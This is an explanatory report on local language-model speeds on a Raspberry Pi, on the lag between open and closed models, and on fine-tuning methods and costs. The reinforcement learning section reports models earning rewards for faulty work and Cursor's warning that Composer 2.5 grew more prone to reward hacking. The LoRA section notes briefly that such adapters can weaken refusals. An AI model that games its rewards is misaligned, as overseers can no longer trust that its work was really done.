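The Pi wrote faster than that, so the program must skip a large part of the file, as one would expect if it only looks up a few rows of the per-layer embeddings. Two other estimates are more realistic:

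17.1 GB/s ÷ 1.432 GB = 11.9 tokens per second

17.1 GB/s ÷ 1.06 GB = 16 tokens per second

The first estimate assumes that the program reads all its working memory for each token. This probably overstates the amount read, because some of that memory holds temporary results. The second estimate counts only 2 billion weights at 4.25 bits each. The measured 9 tokens per second is therefore between 56 and 75 per cent of the maximum speed.

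Several things can account for the rest. Memory chips rarely deliver their rated bandwidth because they pause to refresh their contents and to switch between rows. The cores also have to unpack the compressed weights, read the key-value cache and wait for the slowest core before starting the next step.

The model would take about 17 seconds to answer a 50-token question in 150 tokens, with half a second spent processing the question and the rest generating the answer. The user could start reading almost immediately, and the text would appear at about 38 characters per second, faster than most people read. A 4,000-token document, perhaps six or seven pages, would take 40 seconds to process, and a 200-token summary would take another 22 seconds to generate. Both estimates assume that the model is already loaded, and the one for the document is optimistic because attention takes more computation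 as the text gets longer. If the model generated 2,000 tokens of reasoning before answering, the user would wait nearly four more minutes.

Raspberry Pi also tested llama.cpp, a popular open-source program that runs models on ordinary processors. It needed 4,406 MB for the same model, three times as much, which suggests that it kept the embeddings in memory. The speed comparison is less reliable. The main table lists llama.cpp at 24 tokens per second in prefill and 4 in decode, but the appendix lists 58 and 7. Google's engineers, who developed LiteRT, worked on the report, and one reader commented that llama.cpp runs much faster than this on his own Pi. With the smaller Gemma 3 270M, llama.cpp was faster even in Raspberry Pi's figures, at 39 tokens per second against LiteRT's 23.

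### Other measurements

Most other tests report only the writing speed. *Run LLMs locally on Raspberry Pi 5 for Edge AI*, a guide from Arm, which designs the Pi's processor cores, reports speeds from 17 tokens per second for a model with half a billion parameters to 1.6 for one with 7 billion. Stratosphere tested eight models, and *Supplementary Material for LiteRT-Optimized INT8 LLM for Raspberry Pi4 Deployment* tested five at 8 bits. Geerling ran a model with 14 billion parameters in *How is Deepseek R1 on a Raspberry Pi?*.

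The table multiplies each file's size by the writing speed to estimate how much data the Pi read per second.

| Model | Bits | Software and threads | File | Tokens/s | Data read | Tester |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 0.5B | not stated | Ollama, 1 | not stated | 17.0 | – | Arm |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 8 | llama.cpp, not stated | 0.76 GB | 13.9 | 10.6 GB/s | *Supplementary Material* |
| Gemma 3 1B | 4 | Ollama, 4 | 0.78 GB | 11.5 | 9.0 GB/s | Stratosphere Linux IPS |
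| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 4 | Ollama, 4 | 0.94 GB | 10.0 | 9.4 GB/s | Stratosphere Linux IPS |
| BitNet 2B | 1.58 | bitnet.cpp, not stated | 1.2 GB | 8.1 | 9.8 GB/s | Stratosphere Linux IPS |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 4 | Ollama, 4 | 1.93 GB | 4.7 | 9.0 GB/s | Stratosphere Linux IPS |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 8 | llama.cpp, not stated | 3.18 GB | 2.6 | 8.3 GB/s | *Supplementary Material* |
| DeepSeek R1 distilled 7B | not stated | Ollama, 1 | not stated | 1.6 | – | Arm |
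| DeepSeek R1 distilled 14B | 4 | Ollama, not stated | 9.0 GB | 1.2 | 10.8 GB/s | Geerling |

The largest file is 12 times the size of the smallest, but the Pi reads all of them at 8 to 11 GB per second, about half to two-thirds of its theoretical maximum. Dividing 9 GB per second by a dense model's file size therefore gives an estimate of its speed in tokens per second. For files of the same size, the developer and the number of bits per weight make little difference to the speed.

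Arm's guide uses Ollama, a program closely related to llama.cpp. Ollama uses all four cores by default, so Arm's description of its runs as single-threaded may be wrong. The speeds Arm reports are plausible for a Pi 5.

Turing Pi, which sells small computer boards, reports a faster 14 tokens per second for Liquid AI's LFM2.5-2.6B at 4 bits, using llama.cpp with four threads. Its board has four Cortex-A76 cores like the Pi's, plus four slower ones, and using all eight reduced the speed to 9 tokens per second. But a forum user calculated in *Rock 5A lpddr4x memory bandwidth?* that the board's RK3588 chip has about 34 GB/s of memory bandwidth, twice the Pi's, so a Pi 5 would probably write 6 or 7 tokens per second with this model.

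### Slow answers, heat and long documents

Virtualization Review's *AI on a Raspberry Pi* reports much slower results. Qwen2.5 3B took 17 minutes to finish a fairly simple task on a Pi 500+, a keyboard with a Pi 5's processor and 16 GB of memory inside. The article then tested four models with three questions each, which took over four hours in total. All four models generated less than one token per second. The distilled DeepSeek model took 22 minutes to name the capital of Oregon, generating 631 tokens that were mostly reasoning.

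He blamed the Pi's memory bandwidth and its lack of certain processor instructions, but other testers ran the same models 15 to 20 times faster on the same kind of processor. In his test, Qwen2.5 read the prompt at 0.29 tokens per second and wrote at about 0.25. If memory bandwidth had been the limit, reading should have been much faster than writing, so the arithmetic itself must have been extremely slow, perhaps because the software did not use the processor's fast vector instructions. Anyone who gets less than one token per second from a 3-billion-parameter model should suspect the setup before buying new hardware.

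Heat can slow the Pi down too. According to Engadget's *Here's when a Raspberry Pi 5 could be considered overkill*, the Pi 5 tends to pass 80°C after a minute of heavy load, and without a fan it then reduces its speed. Arm claims in its guide that the processor can sustain its performance without active cooling, but Raspberry Pi recommends a fan for best results. The slowdown would affect work on a long document or a string of questions, but not a single short answer.

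Long prompts take time and memory. Stratosphere gave its models a task with about 5,000 tokens of network logs, and every 3-billion-parameter model failed because the testing program timed out before the model had finished processing the prompt, which would have taken around 15 minutes. This is consistent with CNX Software's results, in which Llama 3.2 3B processed its prompt at 5.4 tokens per second. LiteRT-LM running Gemma 4 E2B would process 5,000 tokens in under a minute at its published speed, so better software and a more suitable model can remove much of the delay.

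Ollama limits context on the Pi to 4,096 tokens by default, even for models that accept more, and Stratosphere had to raise the limit to 8,192. The key-value cache can take up far more memory than the weights. In Stratosphere's test, SmolLM2, which has 1.7 billion parameters, used 5.3 GB of memory although its file is only 1 GB, probably because its attention heads don't share keys and values.

### What small models can do

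Small models work best on short, narrow tasks where the prompt contains the necessary facts. Raspberry Pi suggests Gemma 3 270M for detecting the sentiment of a text or picking out names, after fine-tuning it for that one task. Turing Pi recommends LFM2.5-2.6B for summarising local documents, rewriting notes and checking configuration files, as long as the user pastes in the complete file. It advises against relying on the model's memory for software versions or security settings, which the model can get wrong without sounding any less fluent.

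Coding results are mixed. Turing Pi asked LFM2.5-2.6B for a short script that reports a computer's temperature, memory and disk use, and warns when they get too high. The model kept to the length limit and most other instructions, but got the temperature sensor's units wrong. The sensor reports thousandths of a degree, so a processor at 45°C would appear to be at 45,000°C and set off the warning every time. A beginner might miss this error, which a programmer would spot quickly.

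Tool use is less dependable. To switch on a lamp, for example, a model has to write a command in the exact format another program requires, and one misplaced character can make it fail. Stratosphere reports that most of the models it tested, which date from 2024 and 2025, failed its test of this, and that only BitNet and SmolLM2 passed. But it also praises Qwen models for generating such commands, so its results don't give a clear ranking. Liquid AI claims that LFM2.5-2.6B competes with some much larger models at following instructions and using tools, but Turing Pi did not test this.

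More parameters help even on a Pi. Geerling asked several models to build a to-do list application and to sort a complicated list. The small models on the accelerator board did badly. A version of Qwen3 30B-A3B, which the company ByteShape had compressed to 10 GB, an average of about 2.7 bits per weight, produced a working application on a 16 GB Pi. Users could drag items into a new order and tick them off. Because the model is sparse, it should also generate text several times faster than the 14-billion-parameter dense model in the table, so a sparse model is the better choice for a Pi with enough memory.

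A program can also combine several small models. Raspberry Pi describes a tabletop robot, Reachy Mini, that runs entirely on one Pi 5. One model transcribes speech and another detects objects in the camera image. Gemma 4 E2B receives the transcript and a description of the image, then generates the robot's reply and movements. A fourth model turns the reply into speech. The object detector runs on the Pi's graphics processor so that it doesn't take CPU time from Gemma.

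### Running a model and calling one elsewhere

Many projects that put an AI assistant "on a Raspberry Pi" only send requests to a model on another computer. The Pi records a question, sends it over the internet to a hosting company and plays back the answer. A $45 board can do this with any hosted model, including Kimi K3. Virtualization Review's writer got correct answers to all his questions from ChatGPT and Gemini within seconds. But the assistant stops working when the connection fails, so disconnecting the network is a simple way to check whether the model runs on the Pi itself.

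The other computer can also be in the same house. Turing Pi shows how one board can serve a model to every device on a local network, and a Pi could send requests to a desktop with a graphics card in the same way. Geerling attached a graphics card with 16 GB of memory directly to a Pi 5. The card held the 14-billion-parameter model and did nearly all the calculation, which raised the speed from 1.2 to about 24 tokens per second.

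Model names cause similar confusion. Geerling used a Raspberry Pi to run a Qwen model that DeepSeek had trained on R1's answers, but there were headlines in early 2025 about running DeepSeek R1 on a Pi. The full R1 has 671 billion parameters and a file of about 400 GB, and Geerling needed a server with 192 cores and 512 GB of memory to run it at 4 tokens per second. Ollama lists both models under the name "deepseek-r1", so users have to check the parameter count to know which one they have downloaded.

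## How far open models trail closed ones

According to *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, open models took more than a year to match GPT-4 on WeirdML, a benchmark of unusual machine-learning problems. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, and the first open model to match it was Meta's Llama 3 with 405 billion parameters. Most estimates of the gap in 2026 are much shorter, ranging from two to eight months. These estimates apply to the largest open models, and models that fit on an ordinary computer are further behind.

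### How to turn scores into months

A lag is the time between a closed model reaching a score and an open model matching it. Calculating it requires putting the models on a common scale, finding the first closed model that scored at least as high as the open one, and subtracting the release dates.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, uses its own Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one number. Kimi K2.6 came out on 20 April 2026 and scores 151.6. The first closed model to pass that score was Google's Gemini 3 Pro, with 153.5, on 18 November 2025:

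18 November 2025 to 20 April 2026 = 153 days, or about five months

Closed models had moved on by then. On the day K2.6 came out, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro already had 157.7 points, six more than K2.6.

A lag also grows by a day every day until a better open model appears. If nothing better had come out by 28 May, K2.6's lag would have reached 191 days. Epoch therefore averages the daily lag from 1 January to 28 May 2026, which gives four months. The average from January 2023 to October 2025 was three months.

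The four-month figure is based on a lenient test for catching up. Epoch recalculates the index many times from resampled benchmark results, and counts an open model as having caught up if it beats the closed one in at least 5 per cent of these recalculations. If the open model's main score has to be higher, as in the example above, the average lag rises to six months.

Small differences in score can change a lag by months, because closed models improve in jumps. If K2.6 had scored two points lower, it would have fallen just below GPT-5, which OpenAI released on 7 August 2025, and its lag would have been 256 days instead of 153. Epoch's range for K2.6 runs from 148.4 to 159.3, so two points are well within the margin of error, and the lag for a single model is a rough figure even when given in days.

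### The estimates for 2026

yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, did the same subtraction with Artificial Analysis's index of model ability. Mozilla fitted trends to data from METR, a research non-profit that measures models by the length of the tasks they can complete half the time. It counts length as the time a human expert would need. Reynolds' autumn survey for Hugging Face takes its range from a composite ranking called AI World, according to 凤凰网. CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, ran its own tests of DeepSeek V4-Pro. The newest estimate comes from Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, and it includes both Kimi K3.1 Pro and Amazon's Ergo.

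| Source | Date | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | May | Best open and closed models on many benchmarks | 4 months (6 on the strict test) |
| CAISI | May | DeepSeek V4-Pro and US models, partly on non-public tests | about 8 months |
| yaroslavvb | June | GLM-5.2 and GPT-5.4 on Artificial Analysis's index | 3.4 months |
| Mozilla | September | Trends in the length of tasks models can complete | about 4.4 months |
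| Reynolds | November | Leading open and closed models on AI World | 2 to 5 months |
| Raschka | December | Kimi K3.1 Pro and earlier frontier scores | 93 days |
| Raschka | December | Amazon's Ergo and earlier frontier scores | 177 days |

Mozilla's lag can also be expressed as a difference in ability. It estimates that the task length closed models can handle doubles every 5.5 months, so 4.4 months is worth a factor of:

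2^(4.4 ÷ 5.5) = 1.74

When the best closed model can handle a 12-hour task, the best open one can therefore handle a task of about seven hours.

Mozilla also estimates that open models double their task length every 3.9 months. If both rates held, open models would overtake closed ones in about 11 months, in the summer of 2027. That projection is a reason to distrust the rates, particularly since Epoch's second estimate of the lag was slightly higher than its first.

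CAISI's method resembles the marking of a school exam. It treats each model as a student with an ability θ and each task as a question with a difficulty δ, and assumes that:

chance of solving the task = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

CAISI estimates the models' abilities and the tasks' difficulties by finding the values that best fit the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks. On its scale, every 200 points triples a model's odds of solving a task. V4-Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds are about 12 times as high. If V4-Pro solves a task half the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it about 93 per cent of the time. CAISI found V4-Pro's ability close to that of GPT-5, which was then about eight months old.

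### Why the estimates differ

DeepSeek's own results put V4-Pro level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, both about two months old at the time. CAISI's estimate of the gap is six months longer, largely because it used different tests.

| Test | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| PUMaC 2024 (mathematics) | 96% | 95% | 96% |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 96% | 91% | 90% |
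| ARC-AGI-2, semi-private set (abstract reasoning) | 79% | 63% | 46% |
| PortBench, non-public (rewriting programs in another language) | 78% | 60% | 44% |

All three models get nearly full marks in mathematics, so their scores there don't distinguish them. V4-Pro falls behind on the two tests that its developer could not have prepared for. CAISI chose its benchmarks before it saw the results, so it did not select them based on V4-Pro's scores.

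Epoch AI also warns that open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, plausibly because their developers work harder to raise scores on public ones. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis by the people who run WeirdML, compares a set of public benchmarks with a set of private ones and concludes that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. But the private results may overstate the gap, because people who run private tests often use outside hosting companies to keep their questions secret, and a faulty set-up at the host can lower an open model's score. A faulty host can't explain CAISI's result, because CAISI ran V4-Pro itself on rented processors and reproduced DeepSeek's GPQA score first.

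Developers' own scores are not always too high. Moonshot AI reported that Kimi K3 solved 67.5 per cent of the tasks in DeepSWE, a test of software engineering. K3 scored 69 per cent in Hugging Face's survey, which used the same agent program for every model, according to 凤凰网. Even without inflating any score, a developer can make a model look better by choosing which test results to publish.

Results also depend on how testers run each model. CAISI gave every model the same agent program and token budget, which is fair in one sense but may penalise a model that works best with its developer's own program or needs more tokens. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that K3 cost about as much per task as OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol ($1.04), while GLM-5.2 cost $0.32 and V4-Pro $0.04. V4-Pro would look much better if testers compared models at equal cost instead of at their highest settings.

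All these estimates leave out closed models that the public can't use. Epoch AI notes that the leading companies sometimes hold back their most capable models for safety, commercial or competitive reasons, which makes the measured lag shorter than the true one. Governments can also keep models from the public. Dawn's *China's Moonshot unveils world's 'largest' open AI model, Kimi K3* (2026) reports that, about a month before K3's launch, the US government had Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models withdrawn over security concerns. Unavailable models don't matter to someone choosing a product, but an estimate of how long the world has to prepare for a new ability before anyone can download it should start from the date a laboratory first had it.

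Some of the people making these estimates have a stake in the answer. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* points out that Mozilla campaigns for open models and that its chief technology officer has described the report as partly advocacy. Hugging Face's business depends on open models. By contrast, Interconnects' *Kimi K3 the open weights escalation* argues that many prominent commentators have clear incentives to downplay open models. CAISI is part of the US government, which competes with China, though it published its method and scores.

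In the first half of 2026, open models probably trailed closed ones by six to eight months on unfamiliar problems and three to five months on the kinds of task that public benchmarks cover. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports similar lags on narrower tests, with about seven months on reasoning about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture and six to seven on cyber tasks. An earlier case shows how far benchmarks can mislead. Mozilla's first edition put the gap at close to zero in February 2025, after DeepSeek released R1, according to Business Standard's *Open models match closed AI, but deployment remains real hurdle*. But in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) claim that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work. They consider K3 and GLM-5.3 capable of many of the coding and agent tasks that customers pay Anthropic for.

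### Where Kimi K3 matches closed models

Moonshot AI published K3's results on 35 benchmarks. By the count of scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, K3 beats Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of them, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on 12. Digital Trends' *New open-weight AI from China is toppling the best of OpenAI* and Mozilla give some of the scores:

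| Benchmark | Kimi K3 | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program Bench (writing programs) | 77.8 | 76.8 | 77.6 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (work at a command line) | 88.3 | – | 88.8 |
| DeepSWE (software engineering) | 67.5 | 70.0 | 73.0 |
| FrontierSWE (software engineering) | 81.2 | 86.6 | – |

K3 also beat both closed models on BrowseComp, a test of web research. It does especially well at building web pages. Arena ranks models on this work by developers' blind votes, and K3 entered the ranking in first place.

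K3 is weakest in professional knowledge work. On GDPval-AA v2, Fable 5 leads it by 92 Elo points, which on the usual Elo scale means graders would prefer Fable 5's work about 63 per cent of the time. Moonshot AI concedes that K3 is less pleasant to use than either rival. Open models can also miss facts in long documents. In a test with several facts hidden in a million tokens of text, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro found 89 per cent of them and DeepSeek V4-Pro found 41 per cent. Mozilla gives no figure for K3.

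Moonshot AI adds that Anthropic's service can pass requests to a fallback model, which may have answered some of the questions put to Fable 5. OpenAI's cyber safeguards may also have restricted some of Sol's answers. These scores therefore compare K3 with the products customers can buy, and the closed models might do better without the restrictions.

Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, concluded from K3 that China had caught up. The Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* quotes his view that K3 overturned the conventional estimate of a gap of six to eight months. The subtraction method does give a very short lag for K3. On Artificial Analysis's index, only Fable 5 and Sol scored higher than K3, and Fable 5 was already on the index by 17 June. K3's lag was at least 29 days when Moonshot AI announced it on 16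 July, and at least 40 when the weights came out on 27 July. But the lag is short partly because K3 scored just above the previous generation of closed models, and a slightly lower score would have matched it with an older model.

Moonshot AI reports even better results for K3.1 Pro, but Inc. Russia noted at the model's launch that the company had run all the tests itself and that nobody had checked them independently. According to Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro*, the company reports 65.7 per cent on Terminal-Bench 4.0, against 66.4 for Claude Opus 5.5, 58.2 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 57.4 for Google's Gemini 4 Argon. On Humanity's Last Exam with tools, K3.1 Pro scores 70 per cent and Opus 5.5 scores 67.7. Raschka's estimate of 93 days, from early December, is a better guide to the gap than these scores, by which K3.1 Pro hardly trails at all.

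### The lag on hardware that people own

All these lags apply only to customers who use an open model through a hosting service or own a very large server. Tom's Hardware makes the same point about Mozilla's figures. Open models that fit on one server or one graphics processor score well below the top models. Even those that fit on one processor may need a data-centre processor that a hobbyist can't get. Inkling-Small, for example, needs 180 GB of memory, which fits on one Nvidia B300.

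Epoch AI estimated in August 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match the frontier within a year. Its list of work on open models, which runs to the end of October 2026, contains no update to this estimate, but the scores Epoch published in May 2026 allow a rough check with models of several sizes. The table uses release dates from Epoch and memory figures from earlier sections.

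| Hardware | Open model and date | Score | Closed model that had already passed it | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A server with eight H200s | Kimi K2.6, 20 Apr 2026 | 151.6 | Gemini 3 Pro, 18 Nov 2025 | 153 days |
| A 128 GB desktop such as the DGX Spark | GPT-OSS 120B, 5 Aug 2025 | 140.8 | o1, 17 Dec 2024 | 231 days |
| A 24 GB graphics card | Qwen3.5 35B-A3B, 25 Feb 2026 | 144.9 | o3, 16 Apr 2025 | 315 days |
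| An 8 GB Raspberry Pi or a phone with similar memory | Gemma 2 9B, 24 Jun 2024 | 119.5 | GPT-4, 14 Mar 2023 | 468 days |

The lags are minimums, because Epoch has not scored every closed model and an unscored one may have matched the open model earlier. The lag grows as the hardware gets smaller, from five months on a server to more than 15 months on a Raspberry Pi. The ten-month lag on a graphics card is consistent with Epoch's estimate of a year or less.

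However, each row depends on a single model, and the scores are uncertain. If Qwen3.5 35B-A3B's true score were three points lower, the model would match o1 instead of o3, and its lag would be 435 days. Epoch tested the version that Alibaba hosts, but a 24 GB card can hold only a compressed copy, which is probably a little less accurate.

The figure for the Pi is the least certain because it is based on Gemma 2 9B, which was released in 2024. At 4 bits per weight, that model takes up about 4.8 GB, so a Pi 5 would generate about two tokens per second with it. Newer small models may have a shorter lag, but small models are rarely tested on enough of the benchmarks to get a score, and Epoch gives none for Llama 3.2 3B. For phones and small boards, the evidence supports only the conclusion that the lag was more than a year in mid-2024.

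A small model can also match an older frontier model's score without being able to do everything that model could. As the Raspberry Pi tests showed, small models are much better at working with facts in the prompt than at recalling them. An index that averages many benchmarks can hide this weakness.

### Do open models catch up by copying?

After K3 came out, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot AI of distilling it from the answers of Anthropic's Fable and of using Nvidia GB300 processors, which US export rules cover (The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*). If he is right about the distillation, some of K3's ability depends on an earlier closed model. Open models would trail for as long as they relied on distillation, and closed developers could lengthen the lag by making their models' answers harder to collect.

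The Decoder offers some indirect evidence that K3 was trained on Claude's answers. K3 does much worse on offensive cyber tasks than on general benchmarks. Anthropic's filters block advanced offensive cyber requests, so Claude's answers would contain few examples for K3 to learn from. A model trained on those answers would be good at programming and general knowledge but weak at cyberattacks, as K3 is.

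Other explanations also fit this lag. Open models trail by about seven months on Epoch's furniture test too, even though no filter blocks people from asking Claude about furniture assembly. Open models seem to fall behind on many tasks their developers did not focus on. A developer may also leave out cyber material on purpose. Moonshot AI says it did so for K3.1 Pro, and it could have made a similar choice for K3.

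If the withdrawal came a month before K3's launch, as Dawn reports, Moonshot AI had little time to use Fable's answers. Training a network with 2.8 trillion parameters from scratch almost certainly takes longer than that, so the answers could have contributed only to the last stages of training. They could still have made a noticeable difference, since distillation can work with as few as 1,000 examples. Moonshot AI could also have used answers from earlier Claude models, though that would be a different accusation.

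Training a model with relatively little computation is poor evidence that its developer copied a stronger one. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5 took 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations to train and GPT-5 took 6.6 × 10²⁵, about 11 times as many, though it calls the GPT-5 figure speculative. K2.5, released less than six months after GPT-5, came within two points of it on Epoch's index. Learning from a stronger model's answers is one way to save that much computation. But by Epoch's equally speculative estimate, xAI's Grok 4 took about 86 times as much computation as K2.5 and scored slightly lower, so differences in training methods can evidently have a large effect on how much computation a model needs.

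Developers can also improve a model without training it on another model's answers. Interconnects expects open models to stay close behind closed ones in coding, because public code is plentiful and a program can automatically check whether a model's solution works. A model trained with such checks learns from its own successful attempts and can overtake any model it once imitated. That may be why K3 beats Fable 5 on some benchmarks, which would be hard to explain if K3 had only copied Fable 5's answers.

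Kratsios's second allegation weakens the case that distillation is the main reason for K3's results, since access to better processors would also help explain them. Moonshot AI's training records could settle the question, but outsiders don't have them. Future releases offer a partial test. If closed developers keep their best models private or restrict what customers can extract from them, the lag should grow within a generation or two if open models depend heavily on distillation. If open models keep pace anyway, distillation probably matters less than Kratsios suggests.

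## How released weights are modified, and what the licences allow

The cost of further training for a released model depends on how much of the model one wants to change. The cheapest method trains a small addition to the model and can cost a dollar or two. The most expensive repeats a large part of the original training and costs millions of dollars.

### LoRA

LoRA, or low-rank adaptation, leaves the original weights alone and trains two thin grids of numbers beside each large one. Li, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning for Mixture-of-Experts LLMs*, give the formula:

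new grid = W + (α ÷ r) × B × A

W is the original grid, with d rows and k columns. B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns, so their product has the same shape as W. The number α sets the strength of the addition, and r is called the rank. B and A together contain r × (d + k) numbers. At rank 16, a grid of 4,096 by 4,096 needs:

16 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 131,072 numbers

131,072 ÷ (4,096 × 4,096) = 0.8 per cent of the original grid

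The low rank also limits the kind of change LoRA can make. Every row of the addition is a mixture of the same r rows of A, so a rank of 16 can shift a grid's output in only 16 independent directions. That is usually enough to teach a tone, a format or a narrow task such as sorting customers' messages, because these mostly draw on abilities the model already has. LoRA is less suited to adding a large body of new facts, but it can weaken a model's refusals.

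The result is a small file called an adapter. For a model with 8 billion parameters, an adapter might contain 40 million numbers and take up 80 MB. A host can keep one copy of the model in memory and switch adapters for different customers.

LoRA also works on quantized weights, a combination called QLoRA. The program unpacks each block of 4-bit weights as needed and trains the adapter at higher precision. The 8-billion-parameter model then takes about 4.3 GB instead of 16 GB, so training fits on an ordinary graphics card.

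Merging the finished adapter into 4-bit weights can undo some of the training. In the earlier example of a quantized block, one weight has a stored value of 0.25, and the nearest other values the format allows are 0.1875 and 0.375. If the adapter adds 0.01, rounding returns the weight to 0.25. Users can avoid this by keeping the adapter separate or by merging it into a more precise copy. For Kimi K3, which Moonshot AI published only in 4 bits, a 16-bit copy would take about 5.6 TB, according to the cloud company Thunder Compute.

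### Full fine-tuning

Full fine-tuning can change every weight, so it can alter a model more deeply than LoRA. It can also damage more of what the model already knew. The main obstacle is memory. With Adam, the standard optimizer (the rule that turns errors into corrections), a typical program stores five numbers for each parameter:

| Number stored | Bytes |
|---|---|
| The weight, at 16 bits | 2 |
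| Its gradient, which gives the direction of the correction | 2 |
| A more precise copy of the weight | 4 |
| A running average of past gradients | 4 |
| A running average of their squares | 4 |
| Total | 16 |

For a small model and for K3, this comes to:

8 billion × 16 bytes = 128 GB

2.8 trillion × 16 bytes = 44.8 TB

Sparse routing doesn't reduce the memory needed for training, because training may update any of the experts. Training K3 would fill 560 H100s, or 156 of Nvidia's larger B300s, before the program stored any intermediate results. Some programs save memory by keeping the optimizer's running averages at lower precision.

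### Why expert models are harder to fine-tune

An expert learns only from the tokens that the router sends to it. A narrow set of examples therefore trains some experts heavily and others hardly at all. The router learns poorly too, because the experts it doesn't choose don't run, so training provides no evidence of whether one of them would have done better. A penalty for uneven loads helps in the original training but can hinder fine-tuning. A collection of legal contracts, for example, may need only some of the experts, and the penalty pushes tokens towards the rest.

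There are also many more grids to adapt. K3's routed experts contain about 247,000 of them, and adapting them all at rank 1 adds 1.65 billion numbers. At rank 16 the adapter has 26 billion numbers, more than the whole of GPT-OSS 20B, and training it takes about 420 GB of memory in addition to what the model itself needs.

In October 2026, Li and colleagues published a comparison of ways to adapt three mixture-of-experts models: Qwen3-30B-A3B, Gemma 4 26B-A4B and GPT-OSS 20B. They trained each model on mathematics, where it was already strong, and on recognising what a user wants, where it was weak. They then used MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, and IFEval, a test of following instructions, to check whether the training had damaged other abilities. The table gives averages over the three models and two tasks.

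| What the training adapted | Score on the trained tasks | Change on MMLU-Pro | Change on IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention only | 61.7% | −10.4 | −7.9 |
| Attention, plus one shared addition beside the experts | 67.0% | −1.8 | −1.0 |
| One shared addition beside the experts | 68.6% | −3.3 | −3.6 |
| Each expert's own grids, rank 1 | 68.5% | +0.8 | −1.4 |
| Each expert's own grids, rank 2 | 69.1% | −0.9 | −3.4 |

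Adapting only the attention layers gave the worst results on all three measures, even though every token passes through them. Adapting the experts' own weight matrices at rank 1 worked almost as well on the trained tasks as rank 2, with half as many trained parameters and less damage to performance on other tasks. This helps anyone adapting a model as large as K3, where each additional rank adds 1.65 billion parameters to train.

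The choice of method mattered even more. LoRA tied with DoRA, a variant that separates the size of a change from its direction. IA3, which only rescales intermediate results, scored 41.3 per cent, and training just the last layer scored 39.4. At its strongest setting, a penalty for uneven loads lowered the score from 68.5 to 58.6 per cent. Li and colleagues recommend turning the penalty off or keeping it very weak.

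None of the three models has more than about 30 billion parameters, so applying these findings to K3 involves some guesswork. Qwen3-30B-A3B sends each token to 8 of its 128 experts, so with 15 million training tokens, an average expert processes about 940,000. An average K3 expert would process only 270,000, which makes uneven training more likely.

### Reinforcement learning

Fine-tuning on examples teaches a model to imitate the answers in them. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task, a program scores the attempt, and training makes the choices in successful attempts more likely. This training can update an adapter or all the weights. Coding suits this method because a program can run tests on the code. *Arctic-SWE*, from the data company Snowflake, reports raising Qwen3.5-4B's score from 47.4 to 62.0 per cent on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs.

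This kind of training only works on tasks the model sometimes gets right. If every attempt at a task fails, the scores can't be used to tell which attempt was better. Snowflake's engineers therefore tested training programs on 160 tasks that the model had solved at least once in four attempts. A sound program should teach the model to solve nearly all of them reliably. Two public programs raised its score to about 70 per cent, but one run then collapsed, and in the other the score fell to 36 per cent within two updates before recovering.

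One cause was that the model earned rewards for mistakes, because the software around it repaired badly written commands and ran them. Snowflake made its checks stricter, and the success rate then held at around 80 per cent. Nearly a third of the training tasks Snowflake examined were also faulty, because they accepted a wrong fix. Cursor, the maker of a popular code editor, had a similar problem when it trained its Composer 2.5 model on large numbers of artificial tasks. The company warned that the model had become more prone to reward hacking (earning the reward without doing the work), according to The Indian Express' *Cursor launches Composer 2.5 model for long-running AI coding tasks at cheaper* (2026).

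### Continued pretraining

Continued pretraining resumes the long first stage of training, in which the model learns from huge amounts of raw data. It can add broad knowledge, a new language or even a new kind of input. Kimi K2.5's model card describes about 15 trillion tokens of text and images on top of the original K2, which handled only text. With 32 billion active parameters and six operations per parameter per token, that took:

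6 × 32 billion × 15 trillion = 2.9 × 10²⁴ operations

This is half of Epoch AI's estimate for all of K2.5's training. If each H100 sustained 200 trillion operations per second and cost $2 an hour, this much compute would cost about $8 million.

### What a job costs

A company that trains three times on 10,000 example conversations of 500 tokens each processes 15 million tokens in total. LoRA takes about four operations per active parameter per token, compared with six for full fine-tuning, because it doesn't calculate corrections for the frozen weights.

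Thunder Compute rents A100s, older Nvidia processors with 80 GB of memory, for $1.09 an hour. The table uses this price and Hyperstack's price of $64 an hour for 32 H100s. The assumed sustained speed is 100 trillion operations per second for each A100, about a third of its listed maximum, and 50 trillion for each H100, a twentieth of its maximum. The H100 figure is lower because K3 would spend much of its time moving data and the H100 has to unpack K3's 4-bit weights.

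| Job | Minimum memory | Hardware | Rent per hour | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8-billion-parameter model, LoRA on 4-bit weights | 5 GB | one A100 | $1.09 | 80 minutes |
| 8-billion-parameter model, full fine-tuning | 128 GB | two A100s | $2.18 | 60 minutes |
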